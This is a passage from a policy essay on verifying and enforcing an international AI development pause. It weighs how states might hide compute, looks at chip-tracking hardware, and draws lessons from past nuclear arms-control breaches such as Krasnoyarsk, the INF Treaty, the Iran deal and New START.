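Applied twice, that estimate implies that a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be about 36 times slower, so a burst of progress that would otherwise take one year would take 36. But perhaps the hidden project should be compared with a single leading company, not the whole world. If that company had a fifth of the world's chips, a hidden project with 1 per cent of the world's chips would have a twentieth as many as the company. The same burst would then take about ten years, or about five at the low end of the range.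 A five-year pause that began several years after the deal might not end before the hidden project completed the burst.

Gan assumes that computing power matters less than this, since under the square-root rule a hundredth of the chips gives a tenth of the research speed. Even so, by the simplified formula, a follower that had to hide and did its own research at a tenth of its usual speed would take about 28 months to catch up instead of 12. The window would also shrink more slowly because new chips would go to monitored sites instead of the hidden project, though better algorithms could still speed the project up.

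The reader who quoted the 10 per cent figure objects that China might see slowing America as a goal in itself, so it would gain from signing and cheating even if the covert project failed. This is a good reason not to treat a signature as proof of good intentions. It is a weaker reason to expect a covert project, because China would get the American slowdown by signing, even if it didn't cheat. If inspectors found a covert project, China could lose both the slowdown and its new data centres.

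A reader of the follow-up post quotes the plan's estimate that a well-run Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. A co-author replied that the estimate did not account for the chance that someone would detect the project later.

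Past smuggling suggests that hiding chips on this scale is possible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Plan A would trace chips partly through sales records, which are most likely to be false for smuggled chips. But the smugglers were evading rules that one government had imposed from outside. Under Plan A, both governments would control the chip supply, and inspectors could visit the factories.

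Security hardware on the chips could make the hidden share smaller. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a processor attached to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done and stop it from breaking agreed rules. To train a forbidden model, a state would have to tamper with many of these devices, which would give inspectors many chances to notice.

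One safeguard would be to test one in every thousand finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the tests would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 10,000, they would almost certainly include one. By the earlier calculation for H100s, 1,000 such chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about a month. If the test recognised the tampering, inspectors would know before the chips reached a data centre, so a response could begin before the training did. The devices would protect an agreement only if the parties also accounted for older chips that lack them.

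A state that can't hide enough chips might instead expel the inspectors and use its declared data centres. Because declared computing power grows rapidly under Plan A, a hidden project falls further behind each year, but a state that cheats openly has more computing power to use. Its rival would know at once but would still have to act in time. In Gan's model, the rival would have nearly six months to respond if the breach came after two years of pause. The burst of progress Davidson fears in 2040 could leave it less than a day, so any useful response would have to be ready before the breach began.

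## How states responded to past breaches

Governments have seldom had a response ready when they discovered a suspected breach of a nuclear limit. In six disputes since 1958, the governments that imposed a penalty took between six days and about nine years to do so. Few of the accused states returned to compliance.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear testing for a year unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. The year would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union went on testing into November. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) declared that this released the United States from its offer. He added that the United States would still refrain from testing for the time being, but would reconsider if the Soviet Union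 didn't soon stop.

The last Soviet test took place four days before Eisenhower said in November 1958 that the United States would continue to suspend its own tests, so his restraint can't have caused the Soviet halt. But an American test might have restarted the competition in testing. Neither country tested again for almost three years.

By 1961 it was doubtful that any limit on nuclear testing was still in force. Time reported in 1959 that the Soviet Union had promised not to resume testing until another country did. The American pledge lapsed at the end of that year. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any tests first. France then exploded its first bomb in February 1960, which also freed Moscow to test if Time's wording of the Soviet promise was accurate.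 The Soviet government's announcement on 30 August 1961 that it would test again therefore went against expectations, but it is doubtful that it broke an obligation.

The Kennedy administration still treated the Soviet announcement as a betrayal. The White House (1961) accused Moscow of abandoning serious negotiations so that it could test, and recalled the American ambassador from Geneva. A day later it called the announcement "atomic blackmail". On 3 September, Kennedy and Macmillan (1961) offered an immediate ban on atmospheric tests in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*. Soviet tests continued, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered American tests to resume underground.

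Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961) left the offer open until 9 September and presented the tests as a necessity. In private he was more worried about appearances. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1961), he told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the gravest danger was that "we may seem less determined than Khrushchev".

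Two days after Kennedy's order, the United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) gave more weight to military needs, especially work on missile defence, than the White House had in explaining Moscow's motives. It judged that Western firmness over Berlin had helped determine the timing, and that Moscow had probably decided in late July, after many months of preparing its test sites. Having this analysis earlier probably wouldn't have changed Kennedy's mind.

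The United States exploded its first underground device on 15 September but wasn't ready to match the Soviet programme. During the pause it had dismantled most of its testing facilities, and it didn't test in the atmosphere until the following spring. By then the Soviet Union had fired 45 shots in 65 days. An AI developer that broke up its training teams during a pause could be similarly unprepared to match a rival.

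After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, Kennedy was unwilling to rely on another indefinite moratorium, and he said so in January 1963 (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not ban underground tests. The negotiators settled for a partial ban because they couldn't agree on inspections for a complete one (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

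### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty because it stood deep inside Siberia and didn't face outwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that an American satellite first detected it in July 1983. The Soviet Union had been building it for several years. In January 1984 the Reagan administration called it almost certainly a violation, and a year later it called it a definite one.

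American officials correctly judged that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but they were probably wrong about why it was built. Many of them feared that it would direct interceptors in a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty was meant to prevent. In 1985, the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* offered a more mundane explanation, that the radar would fill the last gap in Soviet early warning.

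Two former Soviet experts later confirmed something close to this, according to Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). The defence minister and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk to save money, because a lawful site in the far north would have had terrible weather and no roads or power. They planned to tell outsiders that the radar tracked objects in space.

Five years after the discovery of the Soviet radar, the United States still had no military response. Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, sent to Reagan in July 1988, explains why. If the president declared a material breach, the United States could suspend parts of the ABM treaty, but no agency had proposed suspending anything. Some advisers warned that declaring a material breach and then doing nothing would look weak. Twenty senators, including Malcolm Wallop,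 wanted the declaration anyway. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, a Pentagon-led study of proportionate responses was due that November.

Under both options in Powell's paper, the United States would penalise the Soviet Union by refusing to sign any new treaty on strategic arms, or on defence and space, until Moscow dealt with the radar. This was awkward for Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a strategic arms treaty.

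The Soviet Union had already tried to deflect or settle the charge that its Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty. A Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, responded to the charge with a complaint about an American radar in Greenland. Construction at Krasnoyarsk stopped in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the station in July 1988, apparently because Reagan's advisers had recommended declaring a material breach. Gorbachev then proposed turning it into an international space centre, an offer Asia Times also mentions.

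American officials looked for a settlement Moscow could accept without too much embarrassment. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the Soviet Union could salvage some of its investment for other uses and that the two governments could issue a joint statement on the treaty.

In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* (1989). The article also reports that he said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole story, and that dismantling the station would open the way to a strategic arms agreement. The Soviet Union and the United States signed that agreement in 1991.

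### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed either party to test a missile at those ranges from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia apparently used this exception. According to the US statement *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018), Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. The two tests together gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range, though each could look lawful on its own.

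The United States was slow to accuse Russia publicly of breaching the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* cites press reports that date the first American concerns to 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests two reasons for the delay: intelligence agencies may have disagreed about the missile's range, or Russia may not have flown it far enough until 2012 or 2013.

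Russia had apparently deployed the missile by December 2016, a year before the Trump administration announced economic measures against the organisations that made it. The administration also began research, which the treaty permitted, on an American equivalent. It promised to stop the measures and the research if Russia complied.

Russia denied violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It didn't acknowledge that the 9M729 missile existed until the United States published its name, and then claimed that the missile couldn't fly 500 kilometres, the range at which the treaty's ban began. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, thought Russian officials kept asking for more evidence to learn how the United States had detected the violation. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania couldn't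 fire cruise missiles. American officials insisted that Russia destroy the missile, and the United States left the treaty that August.

Coats believed Russia wanted to build missiles to threaten Europe while the United States stayed bound by the treaty. Krepon speculates that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away.

Afterwards President Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had none. NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed them. In August 2025 Russia dropped the promise, citing American deployments abroad (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*).

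### The Iran nuclear deal

The United States made the first major departure from the Iran nuclear deal. The 2015 agreement gave Iran relief from sanctions if it enriched uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and kept no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to these limits, but President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles.

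After the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran waited a year, hoping that European governments would make up for the lost trade. It then exceeded the deal's limits in stages. It passed the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, dropped the limits on centrifuge research in September, resumed enrichment at an underground site in November and abandoned its remaining operational limits in January 2020. It said it would reverse these steps if it received the promised economic benefits. Iran was reciprocating in small, reversible steps, but they did not bring the United States back into the deal.

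Iran's breaches grew larger after attacks by parties outside the agreement. Assassins killed its leading nuclear weapons scientist in November 2020. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent, a level Iran reached in January 2021. In April, an explosion damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and began enriching to 60 per cent. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60.

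The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had an unusual penalty called snapback. Thirty days after a participant complained to the UN Security Council, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran by blocking the sanctions. An AI treaty could use the same device to stop the United States or China from blocking a penalty against itself.

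Snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, still required a participant to file a complaint. The United States tried in 2020, but most Security Council members said it had lost that right when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but didn't trigger snapback until August 2025, two months before the option expired. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main enrichment sites.

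The sanctions returned in late September 2025. Iran, Russia and China rejected them, and Iran did not go back to the deal's limits.

### New START

The New START treaty capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them restart. The United States declared Russia in violation in January 2023. A month later Putin suspended Russia's participation and blamed Western support for Ukraine, though his government said it would still observe the cap.

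The United States called Russia's suspension of the New START treaty legally invalid and withheld much the same information as Russia. In March 2023 it stopped sending its twice-yearly figures on its nuclear forces. In June it stopped sharing missile-test data and most notifications about its forces, and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas. It described these steps as lawful countermeasures and offered to reverse them if Russia complied with the treaty.

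Inspections under New START never resumed, but neither government openly abandoned the cap on deployed warheads before the treaty expired in February 2026. American officials thought Russia might have gone slightly over the cap at times in 2024. The United States responded to Russia's breach of the monitoring rules without exceeding the cap. Similarly, a state that lost access to a rival's data centres could close its own to inspectors without starting a forbidden training run, though both sides would then know less about each other.

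As the treaty ended, Trump asked for a new agreement that would include China. China had publicly refused three-way talks, according to Malay Mail's *US accuses China of secret nuclear blasts* (2026).

### The alleged low-yield tests

As in 1961, no treaty clearly binds the parties to the current dispute about nuclear testing. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit every nuclear explosion, but it has never entered into force, and the United States, Russia and China have relied on their own moratoriums. American officials have doubted for years that Russia and China were observing theirs. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* describes a 2019 State Department report that mentioned possible testing by both countries.

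In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Putin responded by asking his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests, though the Moscow news outlet RBC found no announced decision by February 2026.

That month Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave details of one alleged Chinese test. He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 on 22 June 2020, and he thought China had muffled it by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Yeaw also said that "equal basis" meant low-yield tests like the ones he attributed to Russia and China, not a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere. China called the accusation an outright lie and a pretext for American tests.

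The evidence others could check was inconclusive. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no unusual activity in satellite images of China's test site. The organisation that monitors the test ban detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but its head said its network could detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT.

A common conversion for hard rock gives a rough yield of about 5 tonnes of TNT for magnitude 2.75. If a cavity weakened the signal 70-fold, which is near the top of the usual estimates, the yield would have been almost 400 tonnes. Both yields are below the network's threshold, so its failure to detect a test is weak evidence that none took place.

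By the autumn the United States was also trying to improve its evidence. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to the muffled tests that China allegedly conducts. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that Washington was pressing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. Visits could help show what China is doing now, but might reveal little about an explosion in 2020.

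### Comparing the cases

The table separates the Soviet tests of 1958 from those of 1961, and the American exit from the Iran deal from Iran's later breaches.

| Limit and suspected breach | When the other side knew | Main response | Motive the other side saw | Return to compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary test moratorium: Soviet tests, 1958 | Within days | None | None stated | Yes, tests had already stopped |
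| Lapsed moratorium: Soviet tests, 1961 | Announced 30 August 1961 | US orders underground tests six days later | Intimidation, then military need | No; partial ban in 1963 |
| ABM Treaty: Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | US accuses in 1984 and later withholds new treaties | Nationwide missile defence | Yes; breach admitted in 1989 |
| INF Treaty: 9M729 missile | Suspected from 2008 | Economic measures and research in 2017, exit in 2019 | To constrain the US and threaten Europe | No |
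| Iran deal: US exit and sanctions | Announced May 2018 | Iran exceeds limits from July 2019 | Pressure for more concessions | No |
| Iran deal: Iran's excesses | From July 2019 | Air strikes in June 2025, UN sanctions in September | Bargaining power or a path to a bomb | No |
| New START: refused inspections, then suspension | August 2022 | US withholds data from March 2023 | Pressure over Ukraine | No; expired in 2026 |
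| Test moratoriums: alleged Chinese test | Signal recorded June 2020 | US announces "equal basis" testing in October 2025 | Secret weapons development | Disputed |

States did little in the early years of several cases, especially those of Russia's 9M729 missile and Europe's handling of Iran. Waiting seemed to carry little risk. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said the Russian missile would not bring a significant military advantage. Roberts says that governments care most about cheating that threatens them directly. Middle Eastern states, for example, took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. A country with no advanced AI industry might be just as reluctant to punish a breach on another continent, unless it believed that superintelligence endangered everyone.

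Each of these cases began with a suspected breach, so none can show deterrence succeeding, but they do suggest why a threat to match a breach can fail. In 1961, Moscow had strong reason to expect the United States to respond with its own tests, but it resumed testing anyway. If Coats was right, Russia wanted to be free of the INF Treaty, so the threat to end it had little force. In both cases, Moscow resembled the reluctant signatory in the earlier model, which values restraint only slightly more than a race.

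The clearest misperception was at Krasnoyarsk, where the accusers mistook a cheap early-warning radar for part of a missile defence. The mistake did little harm because they didn't act on it quickly. No case in the table is proven to be retaliation for a breach that never happened. The alleged Chinese test could become one if the United States tests in response and the signal turns out to have an innocent cause. American analysts have mistaken a signal for evidence of a breach before, in the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit.

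Iran is the only case that includes physical coercion. The strikes of June 2025 badly damaged its enrichment plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors. They could no longer verify its stockpile, which had included about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Supporters of using sabotage to stop an AI breakout would have to expect a similar result, in which the attack might delay the project but also end the access that revealed it.

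### Why the fastest response was not the most successful

Kennedy ordered new nuclear tests six days after the Soviet Union announced in 1961 that it would end the testing moratorium, and a testing race followed. The United States spent more than six years settling its dispute with the Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was eventually dismantled. Delay alone doesn't explain that success, because the United States also spent years disputing Russia's 9M729 missile, and the INF Treaty still ended.

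Several things distinguished Krasnoyarsk. The United States was withholding a treaty that Gorbachev wanted, and lost little by doing so. The radar was unfinished, so the Soviet military lost a future capability rather than one it already relied on. Gorbachev could also blame his predecessors for the radar. By contrast, Putin had been in power for most of the 9M729's development, and the missile was in service before the penalties began. Because there is only one clear success, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most.

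Krasnoyarsk is also a partial exception to Roberts's finding that states rarely return to compliance without a change of regime. The Soviet state survived until 1991, but its leadership and foreign policy had changed a great deal since it began building the radar.

A response on that timetable would be useless against an AI breakout, because in Gan's model the injured country has months to respond, not years. Withholding a benefit could still work against a slow or partial breach, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, if the violator wanted something that only its rival could provide.

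### What larger studies can add

No dataset seems to record how states responded to suspected breaches across arms control treaties. The closest statistical work covers sanctions and attacks on nuclear programmes.

The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, scores 204 episodes of economic sanctions by how far the target changed its policy and how much the sanctions contributed. By their count, sanctions at least partly succeeded in 34 per cent of episodes. The rate was 51 per cent when the demand was modest and 31 per cent when the aim was to weaken the target's military. These scores depend on judgement. When the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition, he accepted only five.

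Counting how often imposed sanctions worked leaves out the countries that the threat of sanctions deterred. Nicholas Miller looked for such cases by studying which countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1950 and 2000 (*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, 2014). After American laws of the late 1970s made sanctions against these programmes much more credible, countries that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start one. The countries that still did were mostly isolated and had little to lose from sanctions, which seldom stopped them.

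Miller's result is the best available evidence that penalties can deter other states even when they have a poor record against known violators. It also suggests that either China or the United States might be willing to absorb a penalty, because although they depend on each other, neither depends on the other the way South Korea or Taiwan depended on Washington.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either if they had recently fought the other state, if their foreign policies diverged, or if the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic. If AI follows the same pattern, a government's fear of its rival may affect its response as much as the size of the forbidden training run.

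The individual cases above are also a biased sample, because they became famous through public quarrels between governments, and a breach that officials settled privately may have left little trace. The unfamiliar Soviet silos that the Standing Consultative Commission discussed in the 1970s would be almost unknown if the Senate hadn't published the testimony. Some of the facts are also still disputed, since Russia has never admitted the 9M729's range and China denies testing.

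Waiting was safer with these weapons than it would be with AI. A single radar or a few battalions of missiles could not overturn the nuclear balance, and American forces could have destroyed the Krasnoyarsk radar quickly in a war, so Washington could spend years arguing about either without much risk. A government that believed a rival's training run might produce superintelligence within months would have much stronger reasons to act early, even on evidence no better than a seismic reading of magnitude 2.75.
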